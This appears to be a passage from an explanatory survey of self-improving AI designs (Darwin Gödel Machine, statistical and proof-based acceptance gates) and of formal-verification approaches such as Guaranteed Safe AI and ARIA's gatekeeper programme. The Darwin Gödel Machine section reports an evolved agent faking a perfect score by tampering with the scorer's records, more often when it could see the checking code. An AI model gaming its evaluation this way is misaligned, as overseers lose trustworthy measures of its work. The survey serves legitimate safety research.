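The proofs were unfinished. Steunebrink was still writing the formal description of how Sleight runs programs, which the machine would need as axioms, and named Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle. It was also unclear how well existing theorem provers would work, since they are normally designed for reasoning about something fixed, and here they would have to reason about a system that includes the prover itself, which changes as it runs. Steunebrink thought that, as well as proofs, self-improving systems might need occasional tests, and corrections where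 necessary.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* describes another self-improving program that would have the Gödel machine's guarantee, but someone would still have to supply the axioms and the utility function. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), no one had found a feasible Gödel machine until powerful language-model agents arrived. The best-known design based on such agents drops the proof requirement.

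### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one simple coding agent, which can run commands and edit files. The agent's language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, never changes. The agent can rewrite only the Python code around the model, such as the code for its tools and the order of its steps.

In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive. Another language model reads the records of a task that this agent failed and suggests a general improvement, which the agent then adds to its own code. The system tests the new agent on 10 programming tasks. If the new agent can still edit code, the system adds it to the archive and usually tests it on another 50 tasks. The strongest agents are tested on 200.

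An agent can join the archive even if it scores lower than its parent. Agents are more likely to be picked for further changes if they have higher scores and fewer working children, meaning agents made directly from them that can still edit code. Under the formula, an agent that scores 20% and has no working children is about as likely to be picked as one that scores 50% and has nine.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of SWE-bench, a test based on real problems in open-source software, up from 20% for the original agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included a tool for editing part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and a routine that tries a task several times and picks the best attempt.

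Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the design removed. The Polyglot scores below come from a sample of the exercises, and the best agent scored higher on that sample than on the full set.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always changes the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
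| Original agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always changes the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Always building on the best agent so far lowered the SWE-bench score by about ten percentage points. Two of the changes that led to the winning agent lowered the score, so a rule requiring immediate improvement would have rejected both. A Gödel machine could accept a temporary loss, but only by proving that it would help later, and nobody could have proved that here. The evidence is limited because the researchers repeated only the Polyglot run to see how much results vary.

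Some of the improvements depended on the language model. The Polyglot agent had evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini, and with either Claude model it scored only about one point more than the original agent. But the best SWE-bench agent scored 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 19.0% for the original agent with the same model.

Testing also let through failures that a proof might have prevented. Only 51% of the new agents in the SWE-bench run could still edit code. In a side experiment, the researchers tried to evolve an agent that would stop pretending to have used its tools. One agent got a perfect score of 2 without solving the problem, by tampering with the records the scoring program used. The best agent that did not cheat scored 1.67. Cheating was more common when agents could see the code that checked them.

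### Successors of the Darwin Gödel Machine

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several later designs. The Huxley–Gödel Machine chooses which agent to change by estimating how well the agent's whole line of descendants will perform, not just by the agent's own score. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a theorem that, under certain assumptions, knowing the line's true performance would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. A real system has to estimate that performance from tests, so the theorem doesn't restore the lost guarantee. Work in this line continued with designs such as the *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026).

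Scores have risen quickly. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports 56.7% for the Huxley–Gödel Machine on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 78.3% for a 2026 system by Liu and colleagues. The systems use different language models, so the increase partly reflects progress in the models. The paper also mentions AIDE², which keeps a self-change only after an evaluation it cannot see. Hiding the evaluation makes the kind of cheating seen in the Darwin Gödel Machine harder.

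The Darwin Gödel Machine could not edit the procedure that suggested its next change. It also relied on agents getting better at reprogramming themselves as they got better at programming, which would not happen to an agent learning to review papers. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore made the procedure for suggesting and making changes part of the code that an agent can rewrite. The new system matched the Darwin Gödel Machine's gains on Polyglot and did significantly better at reviewing research papers and designing rewards for robots.

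Some of these agents gave themselves a lasting memory and a way to track their own performance. The better self-improvement methods they developed also worked on a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. But the language models and the tests stayed fixed, as did the rule for picking agents in the main experiments. The researchers say they have not shown that self-improvement speeds itself up.

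### Bounding the chance of a bad change

A test on 60 tasks is a rough measure. An agent that can solve half of all such tasks will score more than six percentage points too high or too low about a third of the time. Over many rounds, a system that trusts such scores will probably accept some changes that looked good only by luck.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) requires statistical evidence strong enough to limit this risk over the system's whole life. The developers set a limit on the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement, say 5%, and divide it among all future attempts. One way is to allow a risk of 0.05/(*k*(*k* + 1)) on attempt *k*. The first three attempts then get 2.5%, 0.83% and 0.42%, and the total never exceeds 5% however many attempts follow.

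The guarantee holds only if the system finalizes each proposed change before collecting the test results used to judge it, and a failed attempt still uses up its share of the risk. The changes must also be unable to alter the tests, the data or the program that applies the rule. A Statistical Gödel Machine, unlike Schmidhuber's machine, therefore cannot rewrite its own verifier. The guarantee covers only average performance on the chosen test, not whether a different change would have been better in the long run.

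Wu and colleagues give a formula for how much evidence is enough. The figures below come from applying it to one simple statistical test, with the risk divided as above and a 90% chance of accepting a real improvement. Each trial runs the old and new versions on the same task.

| Attempt | Trials for a 10-point gain | Trials for a 1-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2,400 | 240,000 |
| 100th | 5,000 | 500,000 |
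| Billionth | 13,000 | 1.3 million |

More efficient tests may need fewer trials, but even the smallest figure is far above the 200 tasks used to test the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agents. The billionth attempt needs less than six times as many trials as the first, which partly answers Benja Fallenstein's concern that small risks would add up over a billion changes. Small gains are the bigger problem, because detecting a gain one-tenth the size takes a hundred times as many trials. A mature system that improves in tiny steps would have to run a very large number of trials or give up most of those steps.

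In one experiment, a program could choose among seven levels of detail for estimating the areas under 36 curves. When it accepted any change that did better on eight sampled tasks, 76.5% of runs adopted at least one change that was not an improvement. Wu and colleagues also used their method to train an image-recognition network, accepting one new version and rejecting the next. This shows that the procedure can be carried out, but not how reliable it is over many changes.

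A limit on risk does not guarantee progress, because a system that rejects every change also stays within the limit. Two frameworks from 2026 build on this work or address the same problem. SEA adds a fuller agent design around the statistical gate. Safe Harness distinguishes a system that cannot propose good changes from one that cannot gather enough evidence to accept them.

A system can also do harm by improving its score on the data it already has. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, consider a learner that changes itself whenever it can prove that the change immediately raises its utility. Suppose the learner separates two kinds of points with a polynomial curve, and its utility is how well the curve fits the data. Adding higher powers provably improves the fit until the curve can match any labels, even random ones, at which point the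 learner has learned nothing that would help with new points.

Wang and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, a self-changing learner keeps its guarantee of being able to learn if and only if there is a fixed limit on the flexibility of all the models it could reach. They propose accepting a change only if it improves results on separate data by a set margin and keeps the model's flexibility below a cap that depends on the amount of data. A proof of short-term gain does not protect against losing the guarantee. A Gödel machine with the right axioms and utility function would avoid this mistake, because Schmidhuber's target theorem concerns long-term utility.

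### Changes that provably break nothing

Proving that a change does no damage can be much easier than proving that it helps. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) applies this to a tower of interpreters, where each one controls how the level below it runs. The rule an interpreter uses to apply a function to its inputs is ordinary data, so a running program can replace it. Before the replacement takes effect, a gate requires a Lean proof that it is a conservative extension, meaning it adds new behaviour without changing the results of programs that already worked.

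In the programming language Amin uses, the function comes first, so (+ 1 2) gives 3. The expression (2 3 4) would normally be an error because 2 is not a function. One accepted change makes a number in first position act as a multiplier, so (2 3 4) gives 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, and (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The gate rejects a wrapper that doubles every numerical result, because (+ 1 2) would then give 6 and no valid proof exists.

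A person, a language model or a search program can propose a change, because the gate accepts or rejects it based only on the proof. The gate's own rules can also change, but only if the gate one level up accepts the change. Amin contrasts this with Eurisko, whose heuristics could produce new heuristics without any check that the new ones were sound.

The proof doesn't have to predict how useful a change will be, so it avoids the main difficulty of the Gödel machine. The gate would accept a harmless but useless change, so something else has to pick out the valuable ones. It would also reject some real improvements, such as a fix to an interpreter that had always rounded a division wrongly, because the fix would change the results of existing programs. Amin's example is small, and which systems can work with which gates is still an open question.

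### What no automatic gate can do

These designs all miss some improvements or risk accepting some bad changes. The theorem by Moser and colleagues implies that any automatic gate must do one or the other if it always gives a verdict and the programs it judges are unrestricted. In their simplest example, a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise scores 0. The current program scores 0. The proposed replacement runs the gate on itself and does the opposite of what the verdict calls for:

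| Gate's verdict | Replacement's output | Replacement's score | Gate's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | 0 | Accepted a change that is not an improvement |
| Reject | 1 | 1 | Rejected an improvement |

Hiding the gate's code makes such a program harder to write, but the program still exists. The theorem covers only gates that are programs, so it doesn't apply to a gate that consults a person.

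A gate can easily avoid accepting bad changes by rejecting everything, or avoid missing good ones by accepting everything. A gate that requires a valid proof of improvement, like the Gödel machine's, never accepts a bad change if its axioms are true, but Moser and colleagues show that it must miss infinitely many improvements.

A gate that accepts only proven changes misses infinitely many improvements. A program could list every provable change by going through all the proofs in order. No program can list every true improvement, because some of them replace a program that runs forever, and there is no general way to confirm that a program will never stop. If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, adding them to the provable ones would produce a complete list, which is impossible. The argument does not show that any of the missing improvements would be useful.

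A gate can still correctly judge a fixed number of proposals by their scores in time-limited tests, because the time limit defeats the self-contradicting program. If the gate runs each proposal for at most *T* steps, that program would have to run the whole gate to compute the verdict, which takes more than *T* steps. It would therefore run out of time and score 0.

But the score under the time limit can rise while the true score falls. With six tasks, the series of changes that Moser and colleagues construct looks like this:

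| Version | Solved within the limit | Solved too slowly to count | Never solved | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| After 1 change | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| After 2 changes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After 3 changes | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Each change speeds up one task but makes the program stop solving another that it used to solve slowly. The gate measures only the gain. None of the programs cheats or refers to the gate, and requiring proof wouldn't help, because each change provably raises the score under the time limit.

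A longer time limit would expose the loss at once. Moser and colleagues therefore suggest using short tests for most decisions and periodically repeating the evaluation with a longer limit. They leave open how far the true score could fall between longer tests if the program proposing changes adapted to the schedule.

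## What does a proof about a reasoner leave open about the world?

Suppose a program decides how many generators an island's power company should run each hour, and someone proves that it always schedules at least 200 megawatts more than the highest demand in the forecast it is given. This theorem is only about the program's output, so it would still be true if the generators were broken or had never been built. To prove anything about blackouts, the company also needs a formal description of its generators and customers, and the result applies to the real island only if that description is accurate.

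SRI's *Assurance Cases* makes the same point about formal verification in general. An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe, and a formal proof is one piece of evidence in it. The proof shows that one formal model, usually of a program, is consistent with another, usually of its specification. Engineers must argue separately that the first model matches the real program, that the second captures what people need, and that the verified version is the one in use.

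### The Guaranteed Safe AI framework

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues gave the name Guaranteed Safe AI to a family of methods for extending proofs to physical effects. These methods combine the world model, specification and verifier introduced earlier. An AI system may take an action only if the verifier proves that, according to the world model, the action meets the specification. The specification often sets a maximum probability for bad results.

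The world model doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen. Nora Ammann, one of the framework's authors, explains in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model might only place a temperature somewhere below 50 degrees. Such a model can be written as a set of probability distributions, and the verifier has to show that

P(harm | action) ≤ ε for every distribution P in the set,

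where ε is the permitted risk. If the true probabilities are anywhere in the set, the real risk is also at most ε. Ammann calls a model with this property a sound overapproximation. The verifier cannot prove that a model has it, because that is a claim about the world.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verification methods on a numbered scale. Ammann describes three kinds of proof, two of them with their place on the scale:

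| Kind of proof | Example | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Two subsystems never run at the same time | Not given |
| Sound bound | The chance that a part gets hotter than 15°C is at most 1% | 8–9 |
| Convergence | The estimate is now 1%, and with enough computing time it would become a reliable bound | 6–7 |

A convergence proof is weaker because the computation may not yet have found every way the system can fail. The world model and specification can also vary in rigor, so two systems with "guarantees" may offer very different assurance.

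### A bound on the chance of a blackout

Dalrymple (2025), in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, proposes using the framework for electricity grids, with specifications such as a minimum voltage or a minimum number of minutes of backup power. The island can serve as a simplified example, with invented numbers. Its world model has four parts:

- Demand in the next hour is at most 1,000 megawatts.
- Each generator supplies 100 megawatts and has at most a 0.1% chance of failing during the hour.
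- Generators fail independently of one another.
- A blackout happens if supply falls below demand.

The specification requires the chance of a blackout in any hour to be below one in a million, or roughly one blackout a century.

With 11 generators running, two failures cause a blackout. Each of the 55 possible pairs has a chance of up to 0.001² of both failing, so the risk could be about 55 in a million. With 12 running, a blackout takes three failures. Each of the 220 possible groups of three has a chance of at most 0.001³ of all failing, so the risk is at most 0.22 in a million. The verifier can therefore certify a plan to run 12 generators but not one to run 11.

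The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but the proof relies on at least seven assumptions that it doesn't establish:

| Assumption | How it could be false | Effect on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 generators are running at the start | A sensor reports a stopped generator as running | About 250 times the bound |
| Demand stays within 1,000 megawatts | A heatwave raises it to 1,050 | About 300 times the bound |
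| Each generator's chance of failure is at most 0.1% | Ageing has doubled it | About 8 times the bound |
| Failures are independent | A shared fault stops three generators once every ten years | About 50 times the bound |
| Only a shortage of supply causes blackouts | Unstable voltage shuts down a grid with ample supply | Outside the model |
| The equipment obeys the program | An attacker sends false commands | Outside the model |
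| The proof checker is sound | A bug lets it accept an invalid proof | The bound may be wrong |

The fifth assumption is a serious one for real grids. When Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, experts at Spain's grid operator suspected fluctuations in renewable energy and problems keeping the grid synchronised, according to Dalrymple. A model that included only megawatts could miss such a failure.

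The verifier can drop a doubtful assumption, but the bound gets weaker. Suppose the company no longer assumes that failures are independent. Twelve generators average at most 12 × 0.001 = 0.012 failures an hour. A blackout requires at least three failures in the same hour, so blackouts can happen in at most 0.012 / 3 = 0.4% of hours, or one in 250. Adding generators cannot reduce the risk to one in a million, because the model now allows all of them to fail together in one hour in a thousand.

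The company could instead assume that shared faults happen less than about once in 146 years, which would meet the specification. To be 95% confident of this, it would need about 440 years of records without a shared fault. In practice, it would have to rely on engineers' judgement about how the equipment can fail.

### Dickson's and Hatfield-Dodds's objections

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that this gap between model and world rules out strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats, at least in the near term. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules from which a prover could work out what a complex system will do. Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers verified that bugs would not make its landing software fail, but they had no proof that the rover would land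 safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

Even with complete rules, a prover would need data about the starting state. In 2024 scientists at Google finished mapping a piece of human brain about one-millionth the size of the whole, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At the same level of detail, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes. Dickson also asks how a buyer could know that the machine in front of them matches the proof and has no hidden defects or back doors. Someone using a chatbot over the internet has no way to inspect the system.

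In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that the framework hasn't solved the safety problem but "just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the world model is close enough to reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers list the threats that worry them and ask directly why each one would or wouldn't happen. Proofs about neural networks also may not apply to the network that actually runs if they rely on simplified methods, which treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact.

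The island example partly supports this objection. Modeling the problem helped by replacing a vague worry about blackouts with seven specific assumptions, some of which engineers can check by inspecting sensors and measuring demand. But showing that shared faults are rare enough is almost as hard as showing directly that blackouts are rare enough.

### Can anyone prove that synthesised DNA is safe?

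The sharpest dispute is about machines that make DNA to order, which someone could misuse to produce a dangerous virus. Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds both took advocates of formal proof to want a guarantee that the DNA would not harm people. Dickson argued that this would require simulating the human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds said the proposal would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since scientists don't know what much of the genetic material in people does.

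A defender replied that the critics had attacked a much more ambitious proposal than the one on offer. Tegmark and Omohundro's examples include machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A program could do this by comparing each order with a list, and engineers already know how to verify such programs. Dalrymple and colleagues do go further, suggesting a proven limit on the risk of harmful uses for any given sequence. How much biology the world model needs depends on the specification:

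| Specification | What the world model must describe | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse every sequence on a list of known pathogens | The machine and the list | Harmful sequences may be missing from the list |
| Make only sequences on an approved list | The machine and the list | Researchers cannot order anything new |
| Never make DNA that could harm anyone | Human biology and everything customers might do | Nobody knows how to build the model |

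The critics are right about the last of these specifications. The first is feasible, as the defender says, but a machine that met only that one could still make a harmful virus that nobody had listed. Restricting the machine to the approved list would prevent this if everything on the list is harmless, but it would also stop much of the research that people buy these machines for.

### Replies from Omohundro and Ammann

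Omohundro replied to Dickson that physicists do have a complete account of the basic laws behind everyday events. He cited the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together cover everything in ordinary experience at energies below 10¹¹ electronvolts. Chemical bonds involve less than 10 electronvolts. Engineers also have well-tested models of fluids, structures and circuits, and some scientists have begun writing such models in Lean.

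He added that a proof doesn't have to simulate every event. A weight on an ideal spring, for example, has energy

E = ½*mv*² + ½*kx*²,

where *m* is its mass, *v* its speed, *k* the stiffness of the spring and *x* the distance from rest. The laws of motion keep E constant, so *x* can never exceed √(2E/*k*). If E is at most 1 joule and *k* is 200 newtons per metre, the weight will always stay within 10 centimetres of its resting point. The proof doesn't need the exact starting position, which is a good reply to Dickson's demand for complete data. It does assume that nobody gives the weight a push.

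Other participants doubted that this approach would extend to complicated systems. One argued that scientists usually use experiments to connect the basic laws to large-scale behaviour, and that engineers add generous safety margins for effects they cannot model. Another thought it very unlikely that a brain-sized neural network had any quantity as convenient as the spring's energy. Omohundro agreed that the detailed behaviour of intelligent systems would be hard to predict. His plan is for power stations, computers and other infrastructure to refuse an AI system's request unless the request comes with a proof that it obeys set rules.

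Dickson also accused the framework's advocates of promising a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé replied that the framework allows specifications with a small, stated probability of harm. It does, but some advocates want a stronger guarantee. Tegmark has said that proof should make harm impossible under the laws of physics.

Ammann argues that a model can be useful if it is accurate about a few important quantities. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and the robot then beat most human players. This is evidence that simple models can be useful, but it doesn't show that they can support a guarantee, because nobody had proved a limit on the simulation's error.

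Ammann recommends a runtime monitor in case the model is wrong. This program compares incoming data with the model's predictions and switches to a more cautious controller if they disagree. A related design lets an advanced controller act only if a simpler backup could still bring the system to safety afterwards, so the verifier needs to consider only the next few steps and what the backup would do.

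The guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, and monitoring tests whether it is. This gives people a reason to monitor even if they believe the guarantee, though one critic of the framework argued that monitoring would then be pointless. On the island, a monitor could detect demand approaching 1,000 megawatts in time to start another generator, but it would be little help against a fault that stopped three generators within a second.

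### How far an explicit model limits a planner

The framework lets a planner use knowledge that is missing from the world model, because the verifier uses the model only to check whether a plan is safe. A learned system can therefore choose a plan by any method, but it cannot use one whose safety depends on facts that the model leaves out.

Suppose the island's planner has learned to predict generator failures from vibrations, and correctly estimates that each generator has only a 0.01% chance of failing in the next hour. Eleven generators would then be enough, with a risk of about 0.55 in a million. The verifier would still require 12, so the company would run about 9% more generators than it needed. Engineers could add the vibration data to the model, but they would first have to establish how reliable it was.

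This loss may be acceptable because grid operators are already very cautious. They don't know exactly how close they are to a blackout, so they keep extra fossil-fuel plants running even when renewable energy is available. Dalrymple puts the cost of balancing supply and demand in Britain at over £3 billion a year, and ARIA (2024) gives £7 billion for 2022/3. A planner with an imperfect but explicit model could save some of this money. Proof may even let companies use more capable systems. According to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex*, a project on coordinating small devices connected to the grid, the lack of safety guarantees has kept the industry from adopting learned controllers.

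The loss is much greater for tasks that involve people. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could write a sound overapproximation of human psychology, and what share of valuable work would remain if AI systems could do only what people can verify. Nobody in the exchange estimated that share. If a model allowed every possible reaction to advice, some would be harmful, and the verifier would have to reject all advice. The island model that let every generator fail at once had the same problem, because no number of generators would be enough. Cyc's developers spent decades writing down common sense, and many of their rules still had exceptions.

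Ammann expects AI to help people build better models faster, and for more complex settings. Dickson doubts that it will help soon enough, because experts have already spent millions of hours on these problems and human-level AI would only add more experts. Anthropic's and MIT's verification projects show how much AI can speed up the writing of proofs. They are weaker evidence that AI can speed up the building of world models, because a proof checker can reject a bad proof at once, while finding an error in a model of a power grid or a virus may take years of measurements.

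### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has been trying to apply the framework since 2024. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, initially directed by Dalrymple, planned to build a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI systems within set limits. The Next Web (2024) reported that ARIA intended to demonstrate this in one field, such as balancing an electricity grid. ARIA hoped success would persuade scientists that AI with numerical safety guarantees could manage physical systems better than people can. It also planned to give a single organisation £18 million to develop the machine learning.

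ARIA cancelled that award in 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that new AI models had repeatedly exceeded his expectations, so many of the abilities the award was meant to fund would probably arrive anyway. Funding a dedicated team to develop them therefore seemed much less valuable than when the programme began, and he had thought ARIA would probably select nobody. His leading idea for a demonstration was now a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems.

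Ammann later replaced Dalrymple as director, and the programme published a new plan in May 2026. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI* that the £18 million went to tools that let large numbers of AI agents write and check formal models and proofs. Another reason for the change was that countries had become less likely to agree in time that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers.

Some of the planned tools would extend proof to physical systems. One approach is to train a neural network to find a quantity that behaves like the spring's energy and therefore proves that a system will remain stable. A small, trusted checker then confirms that the quantity has the required properties. Other tools would help people review specifications and assumptions, because Ammann expects these to become the main things people have to trust as AI takes over the proofs.

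ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme will apply its tools to cybersecurity first. It invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, working in eight-week cycles, while a separate team tries to break each system. An earlier American programme, HACMS, showed that verified components such as the seL4 kernel could withstand sustained attacks by security experts, even on a crewed helicopter.

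This change fits the critics' view that proofs work best inside computers, but ARIA gave other reasons for it. Dalrymple said that AI was changing society sooner than expected and that results come faster in information technology than in other fields. Energy, transport and medical devices remain on the list for later. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, Dalrymple has since turned to a different approach to AI safety based on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true.

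Software is an easier subject for a world model because its behaviour can be described exactly. Even so, it is much easier to prove that a program can resist attacks than that it will never harm other systems. A participant in the discussion of Dickson's essay gave the example of a program that sends a series of normal requests to an old database server and triggers an unknown bug. To rule this out, the world model would need the full code of every server that the program might contact.
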